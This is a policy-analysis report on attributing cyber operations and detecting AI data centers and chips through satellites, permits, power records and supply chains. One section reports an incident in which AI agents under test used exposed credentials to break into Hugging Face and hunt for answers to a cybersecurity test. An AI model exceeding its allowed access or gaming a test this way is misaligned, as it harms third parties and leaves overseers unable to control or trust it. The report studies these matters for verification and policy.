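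The complaint also links the machines to a sponsor through Park, who had worked for over a decade for a front company with offices in China and North Korea. Prosecutors connected the company to a unit of North Korean military intelligence. Much of this evidence exists only because the attackers reused accounts and code, so each new operation gave investigators another chance to solve the old ones. They would not have had that chance with a group that struck once and disbanded. No court has tested the charges, and probably none will, because Park is believed to be in North Korea (PBS NewsHour, *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack*, 2018).

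Several governments seem to have known who was responsible for NotPetya well before they could prove it in public. The malware spread from Ukraine through a hijacked update to accounting software, and Ukraine's security services blamed Russia about half a year before Britain did, according to The Moscow Times' *Britain Formally Accuses Russia of Large-Scale 2017 Cyberattack* (2018). In November 2017 the CIA concluded "with high confidence" that the GRU was behind it, but this became public only because officials described it to the Washington Post, whose account Dark Reading's *CIA* (2018) repeated in January 2018. Britain publicly accused Russia in February and the White House followed within hours, as Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported. Meyer's *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018) called such a public accusation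 an "unusual step".

In the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the country's National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. The government then blamed the Kremlin, based on this assessment and "the broader context". A later Foreign Office statement about other GRU attacks, *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*, uses "almost certainly" to mean a probability of 95% or more. The NotPetya statement offers no technical evidence for the assessment or for blaming the Kremlin. Russia's embassy in London replied that the accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

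Prosecutors supplied much more detail in October 2020, nearly three years after the CIA's assessment. *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, from the U.S. Department of Justice, names six officers of Unit 74455 and describes what each allegedly did, which for four of them included developing parts of NotPetya. The prosecutors thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter, several foreign governments and Britain's intelligence services for their help. The indictment ran to 50 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* (2020).

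**SolarWinds.** This operation went undetected for more than a year, so nobody could begin to attribute it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set out the sequence in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). The intruders entered the company's network in September 2019 and practiced by inserting harmless test code into its software. From February 2020 they inserted a back door. Nearly 18,000 customers received it in an update, and the intruders chose a smaller number of valuable ones to spy on. In November 2020 the security company FireEye noticed an intruder in its own network and traced the problem to SolarWinds. By then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for about 14 months. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) reports that the company's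 chief executive dated the breach to January 2019, which would make it as long as 22 months.

FireEye warned SolarWinds on December 12, and the US government ordered its agencies to act the next day, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. By January 5, the outgoing administration had made the first official attribution, judging the operation "likely of Russian origin", as officials recalled in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021). The government took another hundred days to name Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) with "high confidence", in the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021).

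The advisory that accompanied the announcement told network defenders which software flaws the SVR exploits, but it does not show outsiders how the government knew that the intruder was the SVR. GAO found that some American agencies had preserved less data than others, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. Among the allies, Britain publicly named the SVR, while the European Commission blamed Russia without naming the agency, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*.

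**GTG-1002.** AI companies have recently begun to attribute cyber operations. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published its account two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible and had AI carry out up to 90% of the intrusion work. A group that uses a company's model through the internet leaves records with that company, which can reveal attacks on many victims at once. The group could avoid leaving such records by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

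Anthropic now tracks many such groups. Malpedia's catalog entry for the GTG-1002 report (2025) also lists 37 GTG numbers in connection with a report Anthropic published in September 2026. A GTG number does not necessarily mean that the company knows who is behind the activity.

**Hugging Face.** Three days after the attack ended, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not know who had sent it. The agents had taken thousands of actions from short-lived computing environments and had kept moving their control channels between public services. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company could not determine which model was involved, or even whether it was commercial or open-weight. The best clue was the intruder's choice of target. Tom's Hardware's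 *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* recounts that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, observed it browsing cybersecurity datasets and ignoring anything a human thief could sell.

That clue was accurate, because the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. But OpenAI, not Hugging Face, traced the attack to them. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19 and found that its agents had been using exposed Hugging Face credentials. It contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, and on July 20 concluded that its agents were probably behind the attack. Nobody knows how long Hugging Face would have taken to identify the attacker without OpenAI's admission.

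OpenAI might have acted sooner. On June 27, a monitoring tool had alerted it to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to the right set of tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week afterwards, even though it owned the machines and could read the agents' messages.

OpenAI later published a 37-page report, and two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This is far more evidence than governments usually release about a cyber operation. It establishes which organization was responsible for the agents, but by OpenAI's account no human had intended the attack, so there was no sponsor to find. A rival government with only the technical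 clues could easily have mistaken the accident for a deliberate operation. The outside researchers' independence was also limited, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

### How often attribution succeeds

Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones. The best public data come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. The project collected them from more than 220 public sources and 600 Twitter accounts.

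EuRepoC's publications give different impressions of how often anyone attributes cyber incidents. Its *Attribution Tracker*, an online tool that has followed attributions since 2022, reports that the "vast majority" are attributed. Rottinger and colleagues, who work on the same project, write that most incidents remain unattributed. This is probably partly because the tracker counts criminals' and activists' own claims of responsibility. Timing also matters, because Rottinger and colleagues, writing in February 2026, looked mainly at incidents from 2025, which investigators had had little time to solve.

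They recorded 41 ransomware attacks on EU targets for 2025, of which 23 (56%) were publicly attributed to a named gang. Ransomware attacks should be among the easiest to attribute, because a gang that wants a ransom has to contact its victim and usually gives its name. Even so, most of these attributions do not include a country.

Technical reports, chiefly from security companies, are the most common form of attribution in democracies, well ahead of official statements. The United States produces more attributions than any other country, and Slovakia produces the most in the EU because one large security company has its headquarters there. Most attributions are to actors from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Those countries are very active, but the data would probably look different if their security companies published as much as American ones do.

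Most of the attributions in the tracker came within four months of the start of the incident, but some took 50 months or longer. By that standard, the Sony, GTG-1002 and Hugging Face cases were typical, while NotPetya and SolarWinds were slow. Official statements and criminal charges generally take longer than leaks or the attackers' own claims. The four-month figure covers only the incidents that somebody eventually attributed. If investigators solved a tenth of all cases within a week and never solved the rest, the typical delay would still be under a week.

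The tracker also shows attribution becoming faster over the years, but there is reason for caution because some of the slowest cases from recent years are still missing. An incident that began in January 2025, for example, cannot yet have taken 50 months to attribute. If investigators eventually solve these slow cases, the average time for recent years will rise.

Every count of this kind also leaves out operations that nobody has discovered, which is a larger gap. Suppose that hackers carry out 1,000 operations in a year. Victims notice 400, the public hears about 200, and somebody names a culprit in 120. A database built from public sources would show an attribution rate of 60%, but the true rate would be 12%. SolarWinds is a real example of an operation that such a count would have missed. A database compiled in October 2020 would have left it out, although it was one of the most important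 espionage operations of the decade and had been running for at least a year.

Public databases also omit known attacks. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2024* cites the consulting company NCC Group's count of 5,236 ransomware attacks worldwide in 2024. EuRepoC itself recorded fewer than 800 operations of all kinds that year, because it concentrates on politically relevant ones. There is an error in the other direction when databases miss attributions that governments have made but not announced. For several months, a public database would have shown no American attribution of NotPetya, although the CIA had already made one.

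### Hard to attribute, or hard to prove?

An older view is that attribution is the central obstacle in cyber conflict, because victims usually cannot tell whom to punish. The later view, which Rid and Buchanan and then Egloff helped develop, is that capable states can usually identify their attackers but often cannot show their proof.

The famous cases mostly support the later view. In all three of the older cases, American agencies reached a confident answer within months of learning about the attack, but the detailed evidence took years to appear, if it appeared at all. What prosecutors later published about Sony and NotPetya agreed with the intelligence agencies' earlier statements. This is weak evidence that the agencies are reliable, since prosecutors from the same government are not an independent check.

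Political decisions explain some of the delays. In 2025, Germany officially blamed a Russian state group for an August 2024 intrusion into its air traffic control company, though the press had pointed to Russia shortly after the attack. Governments also rarely make accusations together. Rottinger and colleagues found no joint attribution in 2025 of a specific incident against an EU member state, and only five for incidents elsewhere. *The Attribution Dividend*, published by the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), argues that EU states should coordinate their technical, political and legal attribution. This advice assumes that attribution is a skill governments can improve, as the later view implies.

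However, the later view applies mostly to powerful states and large attacks. In August 2025, somebody broke into Miljödata, a company that provides software to Swedish local governments. The attack affected about 200 municipalities and regions, and data on 1.5 million Swedes later leaked. Half a year later, nobody had publicly attributed the attack. The attackers had asked for only 1.5 bitcoins, and intelligence agencies may have had higher priorities. The older view is still accurate for most victims, who cannot call on an intelligence agency such as the CIA.

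The evidence for the later view also has a selection problem. Governments have good reason to announce their successes and little reason to describe the major cases they failed to solve, so the public record cannot show how many major cases remain unsolved.

Even a correct attribution is less persuasive when the evidence is secret. An ally that trusts British intelligence can treat "almost certainly" as strong evidence, but a neutral state may believe that Britain would have accused Russia in any case, and so learn almost nothing from the accusation. This is a problem for a government that needs other countries to join in sanctions, though it may not be for one that wants to retaliate alone.

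For MAIM, the relevant comparison is a serious attack by one state on another that has excellent intelligence agencies. The record suggests that the victim would probably find out who did it. This leaves less room than many writers assume for training runs to be easier to attribute with certainty eventually, but they could still be much easier to attribute quickly and to prove publicly. Of the five cyber cases, only the Hugging Face breach was publicly attributed within ten days, the time a run on all of Colossus 2 might take, and the company responsible for the breach made that attribution itself.

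## What satellites, permits and power lines show about large data centers

An analyst looking for AI projects can start with the equipment, which stays in one place for years, whereas investigators of a cyber operation start with a victim and try to work back to a culprit. In November 2026, Epoch AI's public dataset covered 96 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, or 19.6 GW with cooling and other overhead. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 11 GW. Epoch AI's analysts work mostly from public sources and commercial satellite images.

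The dataset is strong evidence that outsiders can find and measure many large data centers. It is weaker evidence that they could find one its owner was trying to hide, because the search usually starts from information that the owner, the press or a local government has made public.

### Finding a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media, other databases and their own earlier research. The New York Times, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they looked over the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for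 Prometheus, a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio.

The Mississippi buildings' resemblance to Amazon's other data centers was evidence about the owner as well as the location. Amazon reuses its designs, so a building in its usual style is much more likely if Amazon owns it than if another company does. But the analysts knew to look for Amazon before they saw the buildings. They would have found it harder to identify the site if its design had been unfamiliar and nobody had mentioned its owner.

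Analysts confirm that a building is an AI data center by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Cooling equipment is the most useful sign, and usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. The generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the walls. The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China a building often covers it. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

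The price of satellite images is one reason to start with a list of candidate sites. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters, enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimeters, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, one pass over Texas would cost about $10 million. A government could afford that, but a small research group has to know roughly where to look.

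Permits can supply a data center's address. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and many local governments publish the applications online. An application may list the number of generators, the power of each, the number of planned buildings, and the owner. Analysts can sometimes read it before construction starts. However, the listed owner may be an obscure company. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that developers often work through opaque holding companies for as long as they can, and gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which belonged to Meta.

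### From cooling equipment to chips

The analysts next estimate how much power the site can use. Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment limits how many chips can run. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then give the power:

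*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*total facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

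At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW by standard conversions. The two figures agree closely, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the dataset's entry for the site, lists just 79 MW of IT power for each finished building. Spare cooling capacity might explain the difference. Even an accurate estimate of cooling capacity isn't enough to determine how much power the computers use.

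The last step converts power into chips:

*number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)*

Many systems need about 1.74 times as much IT power as their chips alone draw, so a site with 100 MW of IT power can run about 57,000 chips that draw 1 kW each.

Satellite images don't show which chips a building contains, and Epoch AI usually has no direct information about them. It infers the type from the chips the owner had recently acquired when the building opened. All three buildings at Omaha have the same estimated power, but their estimated computing capacity is about 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first, 48,000 for the second and 111,000 for the third, because Google's newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. The computing estimate therefore depends partly on attributing the site correctly. If the chips belonged to a tenant with older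 hardware, the power estimate could be accurate but the computing estimate far too high.

The dates also rely heavily on estimates. The third building was almost complete in the latest high-resolution image, from May 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that it began operating on June 30. That building holds more than half of the computing capacity currently listed for Omaha.

Product specifications suggest that the cooling model behind Epoch AI's power estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In practice it has been more accurate. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect, and in other cases they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value from another source. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those reference values, so the comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. The worst published mistake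 came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size.

Several independent sources give a more reliable answer than any one of them. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas data center that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* claims that analysts can estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins", which is a fair description of Abilene but fits Colossus 1 less well. For Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

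Errors of this size would be a serious problem for inspectors enforcing a precise limit on computing capacity, but they matter less for judging whether a site is one of the few frontier data centers. Even the low estimate for Colossus 1 makes it a very large site.

### When images contradict owners and permits

The Federation of American Scientists studied two sites in detail to find out what imagery adds to other public information. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's dataset, so the study is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI's methods, but it does compare dated images with specific claims.

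The first site is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer, Khazna, planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before is consistent with this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil inside it. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and builders were apparently still laying concrete in late May and June. The steel was nearing completion only around August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company's schedule also slipped. It first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase alone.

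At the second site, Colossus 1, the images contradicted a permit. In 2024 the authorities offered xAI, now called SpaceXAI, permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In spring 2025, photographs taken from a chartered airplane showed 35. An analyst who had used the permits to estimate on-site generation would have missed more than half of the turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from that October shows 12.

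Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes another exaggeration. Fermi America says on its website that its Project Matador is under construction, but satellite images show no noticeable building work for months. Fermi had not signed a tenant.

Khazna and Fermi overstated their progress, presumably to impress customers and investors. A government with a secret project would want to hide its progress. These cases show that imagery can be used to disprove a known owner's claims, but they are only indirect evidence about unannounced projects. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. An analyst could not have told from it that a data center was coming or that Khazna was behind it.

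Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite imagery is of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from it. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that satellite images cannot show chips, but says they can be used to independently verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

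The two sides disagree less than it might seem. Epoch AI relies on permits, company statements and data on chip ownership for its published estimates of power and chips. Heim and Pilz are largely right about images alone, but their objection is weaker against an investigation that combines images with other records, as a government would in practice.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite imagery well suited to following the construction of data centers but poorly suited to finding them, which matters more for attribution. It says even very large data centers may look too generic to recognize without knowing the location beforehand.

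### How many data centers outsiders miss

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure that it covers 15% of frontier AI chips, which is out of date. Epoch AI had already given that figure for November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. For November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimates 45%, roughly three times as much, but this is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%.

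An increase this fast suggests that the earlier gap came largely from limited search effort rather than successful hiding. Much of the remaining gap probably has the same cause, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and its coverage is concentrated in the United States, where many permits are public. But nobody can say how much of the missing 55% consists of sites that no one has looked for and how much consists of sites that a thorough search would miss.

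One could test the second possibility directly by measuring how many known data centers an observer can recognize from above. Joshua Clymer did something close to this in 2025 with his Data Center Classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe. The classifier recognized every site in the sample above 10 MW and none below. The four sites it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of them was a small university cluster. The sample evidently contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might begin to fail anywhere in that range.

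Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites in the test, so it is hard to judge how much the perfect score means. A classifier that misses a quarter of all large sites would still have about a 6% chance of finding every site in a test of ten, but almost no chance in a test of 500.

They also give no false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier mistook for data centers. That rate determines whether the classifier is practical for searching a whole country. Suppose a country has 500 data centers above 10 MW and 200,000 other large buildings. A classifier that found all 500 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings would flag 2,500 in total, 2,000 of them by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 0.1%, it would flag 700, and 500 of those would be data centers.

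Analysts could check either list using better images and permits, but they could not treat a flagged site as identified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) accordingly proposes using satellite images and open sources to pick suspect sites for inspectors to visit.

### Why smaller sites are harder to see

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the outward signs of a data center vary with its size, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. The table summarizes their analysis for sites that nobody is deliberately hiding.

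| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling equipment | Yes |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | With difficulty |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

About 2,000 square meters can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the building itself is not very informative, but heavy cooling equipment on a building that small stands out. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A group of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore a good reason to look more closely.

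Cooling equipment is mostly no longer a useful clue at 1,000 H100-equivalents, because the air-cooled chillers that such a site needs also appear on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container and has air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The type of cooling equipment is a less reliable guide to size than this analysis implies. Stargate Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, which Koopmanschap and Barten associate with sites of about 1 MW, but each of its buildings draws more than a hundred times as much power. Its chillers are conspicuous because there are so many of them. A chiller with a cooling capacity of 300 tons removes about 1 MW of heat, so a 1 MW site needs one or two and a 10 MW site needs about ten.

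Amazon's standard buildings are a more serious exception. They have no obvious fans on the outside, but Epoch AI notes that a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips pack more power into the same space.

Electricity records offer a second way to search for data centers. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but a data center's load stays high around the clock. So do the loads of many other customers, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest drawing up to 500 MW. A utility would notice a 10 MW load but could not tell from its size alone that the customer was running AI chips. A 100 kW load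 would not stand out among those of millions of ordinary businesses.

The two methods work better together, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power. But the electricity company has to cooperate, and a rival government's utility is unlikely to do so. A site can also generate its own power, sometimes at a distance. 404 Media reports that xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi.

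Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single study, Clymer's. The threshold is best read as the smallest size at which public researchers have shown they can recognize a data center, under favorable conditions. Smaller sites might still be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the open literature describes.

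Sites below the threshold still matter for AI policy. A model like DeepSeek-R1 needs about a thousand H100s, and a building that holds them might look like a supermarket from above.

Detecting even larger sites would be uncertain if their operators actively hid them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect that hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They stress that this question has received little study. From chip sales, they estimate a rough upper limit of about a million chips for the largest hidden cluster. That limit is only modestly reassuring, because it is close to the size of Colossus 2.

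Building underground would hide a data center from ordinary imagery, but the digging might still be noticed. Scher and Thiergart point out that states already use geophysical sensors to detect it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, such sensors have to be near the suspected site, so states can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

### Who owns the building, and who uses it

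Once analysts have a site's coordinates, they know which country it is in. This is useful even if they learn nothing else, because a worried rival then knows which government to approach, and that government can usually send inspectors or have the power cut off.

A data center's owner is harder to identify than its location but usually leaves some record. The owner has to buy land, apply for permits, order equipment and pay for electricity, and the seller, permitting agency, supplier or utility may disclose its name. At Colossus 1, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image with two of the substations marked. It later announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for 150 MW more. The Federation of American Scientists used the marked image to estimate the capacity of a third substation.

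Such records are less complete in countries that publish fewer permits. Epoch AI's summary of the largest sites it tracks lists an American owner for each of the top four. For the fifth, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, it lists only the site's name and power (473 MW). DayOne presumably runs the buildings, but another company could own the chips.

A tenant leaves even less public evidence. It doesn't need a building permit or a substation, only a contract with the owner, which the two can keep private. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others. In 2025, 404 Media quoted Epoch AI as saying that the arrangement for a given data center is "sometimes" secret. Epoch AI now says "often". Another year of research helped it find many more data centers, but identifying their users did not get easier.

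Google Omaha shows that a site's user can be uncertain even when much else about the site is known. Epoch AI dates the clearing of the land to November 2021 and the opening of the first building to April 2024. It lists Google as the owner, but lists the user only as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". This uncertainty would hardly matter to a government that wanted to hold somebody responsible for the site, since DeepMind is part of Google. But it leaves the site's purpose unclear, because Google could also use the chips for its search engine or rent them to cloud customers. If the owner and the user were unrelated companies, or came from different countries, not knowing the user would also be a problem for attribution.

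A data center's purpose is hard to observe because it can change without construction. A company needs months or years to add cooling towers, and satellites pass over many times in that period. But it could switch a building full of chips from serving customers to training a new model in a day. It can also be hard to tell whether a known data center is meant for AI at all. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others.

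*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, a 2026 study of AI's effect on the climate, had to sort data centers into these two groups. It trained a statistical model on facilities with public evidence of AI hardware, AI workloads or purpose-built infrastructure. Many owners disclose very little, so the study treated the remaining facilities as unlabeled rather than assuming they had nothing to do with AI. It used the model to identify sites where evidence of AI was more likely than average, but did not claim that the model could classify any one facility with certainty.

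Thermal images can show whether a site is running. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale. The satellite company SatVu said that heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards revealed activity at the site. Thermal images might also help to expose an active site that its owner described as unfinished or idle. But bitcoin mines and AI data centers both run hot day and night, so heat alone is poor evidence of what the machines are computing. To recognize a training run, an observer would need access to the machines or more detailed measurements of the site's power use.

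## What chip sales, money and staff reveal

Analysts who have found a data center can try to identify its owner by checking records of who sold the chips, who paid for them and who works there. These records can include a company's name, which satellite images rarely show. They can also lead analysts to projects that satellites miss.

### A supply chain with few sellers

Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on the same few manufacturers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an international agreement could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. They also think covert factories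 could not currently produce frontier chips.

Malware has no supply chain like the one for AI chips. An attacker can write it at home or copy it for free, and usually no manufacturer has a list of customers.

Investigators can also check reported chip sales against the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates how many logic wafers and how much packaging and memory the leading chip designers use each quarter. If the designers used far more memory and packaging than their reported sales required, investigators would have reason to suspect unreported production. The estimates are probably too rough to reveal a few thousand missing chips.

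China's own chips are the main exception, because American investigators cannot demand Huawei's sales records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, at least on paper. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2. That is still enough for the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example, which needed that much capacity for 145 days.

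### Who owns the world's chips

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power but rarely reveals how much each customer buys, so Epoch AI has to infer this from several sources. Nvidia disclosed that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Financial analysts estimate how that revenue divides among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

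Epoch AI then compares the estimates with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI considers this unlikely and raises its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in mid-2026, give the following totals from this work.

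| Owner | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies outside China | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Others | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

The table's figures for chips are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI *computing power* at the end of 2025, which matches the table. One new chip can equal several H100s, so the number of physical chips could be quite different.

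To "trace" a chip here means to assign it to an owner in a statistical estimate. Nobody outside the industry has a list matching 15.7 million serial numbers to companies. A government that could demand sales records from Nvidia and its distributors could do much better.

Even a correct entry may not name the legal owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors own part of some data centers through joint ventures or companies created for the purpose. Epoch AI credits the chips to the technology company that controls them, which is sensible for attribution. But an investigator who started from a property or loan record might find only the investment company's name.

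The table's figures are already old. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it makes with Google, a tenth of the table's total. Ownership has also become more concentrated, which should help with attribution. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But if the untraced share stays constant, the number of untraced chips doubles when the total does.

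### What the untraced chips could hide

The "others" row contains 3.36 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2, but these are spread across many owners. They include smaller owners such as Tesla, for which Epoch AI has good estimates, and many other cloud companies and customers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these chips, so they put the largest hidden cluster at roughly a million chips at most. A cluster that large would require one actor to own nearly all the untraced chips.

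The limit is less certain than it sounds because it is the difference between two uncertain estimates. If Epoch AI's total were 10% too low, there would be another 2 million H100-equivalents to account for. Delays also add some uncertainty, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler that has not yet passed the chips on.

A secret project could also use chips that investigators have already traced. A company with 2 million chips could assign 100,000 of them to an undeclared training run, and investigators would still have the right owner listed for every chip.

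### Smuggled chips

The United States has banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the ban. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. The "Chinese companies" row in the table excludes these chips, most of which are presumably counted in the "others" row under their first buyers.

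Epoch AI made two estimates. It got a median of about 530,000 by adding up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, then adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases. It got about 700,000 by multiplying the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each sells. The agreement between the estimates lends them only limited support, because both draw on some of the same cases.

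Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected cases. Epoch AI guesses, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%.

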